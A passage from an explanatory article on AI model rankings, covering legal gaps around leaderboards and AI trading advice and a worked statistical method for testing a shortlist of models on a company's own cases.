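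General disclaimers probably do little for leaderboard users too. Artificial Analysis's caveat about its index is true but includes no advice on what to do. The fund experiments suggest that a specific instruction would work better, such as "these five models are too close to separate, so try the cheapest on your own work first". Those experiments tested investors, so this is an inference, but a leaderboard could easily test it on its visitors.

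Loss limits may work better for AI agents than for traders. A trader can lose money before any software reacts, but a company can prevent an agent from spending more than 100 dollars or deleting files that have no backup. Such limits reduce the damage from an error, whatever the model's rank.

### Where the law stands on AI rankings and advice

No law appears to set standards specifically for AI leaderboards. AI laws have mostly concerned the companies that develop or use models, not the organisations that rank them. General rules against misleading advertising could still apply to a company that makes false claims about a model's rank. In financial services, EU and British rules require marketing to be fair, clear and not misleading, so a broker that advertised a trading agent by citing its model's place in a chat ranking might have to show that the ranking was relevant.

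The law covers some AI investment advice. Guan explains that American regulators hold registered "robo-advisers", which give automated investment advice, to the same duties as human advisers. One of dub's premium portfolios follows ChatGPT's analysis, and the company's registered adviser is responsible for that portfolio. ESMA's test depends on whether the client decides on each trade, so replacing a human leader with an AI model shouldn't by itself remove a firm's duties.

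These protections still have gaps. IOSCO acknowledges that some brokers offer AI-based algorithms as leaders, but it left them out of its good practices because it had too little evidence of harm or conflicts of interest. Responsibility is also less clear when customers build their own agents with a broker's tools, since the broker can argue that the customers direct their own trades. Robinhood used a similar argument when Massachusetts accused it in 2020 of making recommendations through its app without considering customers' interests. The state's highest court upheld the rule behind that case in 2023, but the rule applies to brokers that give recommendations or advice, and a tool that carries out a customer's own instructions may not give either.

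The suitability check has no general equivalent outside finance. When people ask a chatbot which supplier to use or how to word a contract, nobody else has to find out whether the model fits their needs, so they have to do it themselves.

### Testing a shortlist on 50 of your own cases

An insurance company that wants a model to read claims and decide which department should handle them can start with the ranking based on the most similar tasks and treat tied models as equals. It should remove any that cost too much, don't meet its privacy rules or have poor safety results, then keep three or four, including a cheap one.

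The company then picks 50 past claims at random, so that staff don't choose only the easy or memorable ones. Before running any model, it writes down the correct department for each claim. It gives every model the same instructions, and the person marking the answers shouldn't know which model produced them.

If a model gets a share p of n cases right, the standard error of its score is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

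If a model gets 80% of 50 cases right, the standard error of its accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or about 5.7 percentage points. The 95% margin is about twice that, so the model's true accuracy on such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%.

Suppose model A gets 42 claims right and model B gets 39. The gap is six percentage points, but its standard error would be about eight points if the two scores had independent errors. Because both models read the same claims, the company can compare them more precisely by counting only the claims that one model got right and the other got wrong. Say A alone was right on seven of these and B alone on four. Eleven coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 55% of the time, so this result is almost no evidence that A is better. Chance would be an unlikely explanation only if A had been right on at least ten of the 11.

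More cases would help, but if the models kept disagreeing at the same rate, the company would need about 240 claims for a six-point gap to be twice its standard error.

The company can choose a model without settling which is better. If true success rates on the shortlist have a standard deviation of about five percentage points, as in the earlier example, the best estimate of A's real advantage is about three points. On 1,000 claims a month, that is about 30 fewer mistakes. If each mistake costs $5 to redirect, A would save about $150 a month. If A costs $300 a month more than B, the company should choose B, even though A did better in the test.

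When a company tests more models, luck tends to inflate the best score more. If five equally good models had scores with independent errors and a standard error of 5.7 points, the best score would be about 6.6 points too high on average. The company should therefore test the top-scoring model on a fresh set of claims before relying on the result.

Fifty cases are also too few to show how often rare, serious errors occur. A model that makes no serious errors in 50 claims could still make them in nearly 6% of all claims. If a serious error would be expensive, the company needs a much larger test or a person to check the most important decisions.

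It should keep the 50 claims private and run them again whenever the developer updates the model. Suppose A then fails nine claims it used to get right and gets two right that it used to fail. If the update had not made A more or less accurate, a split at least that uneven would still happen by chance about 7% of the time. That is low enough to justify testing more claims before letting the new version work unchecked.
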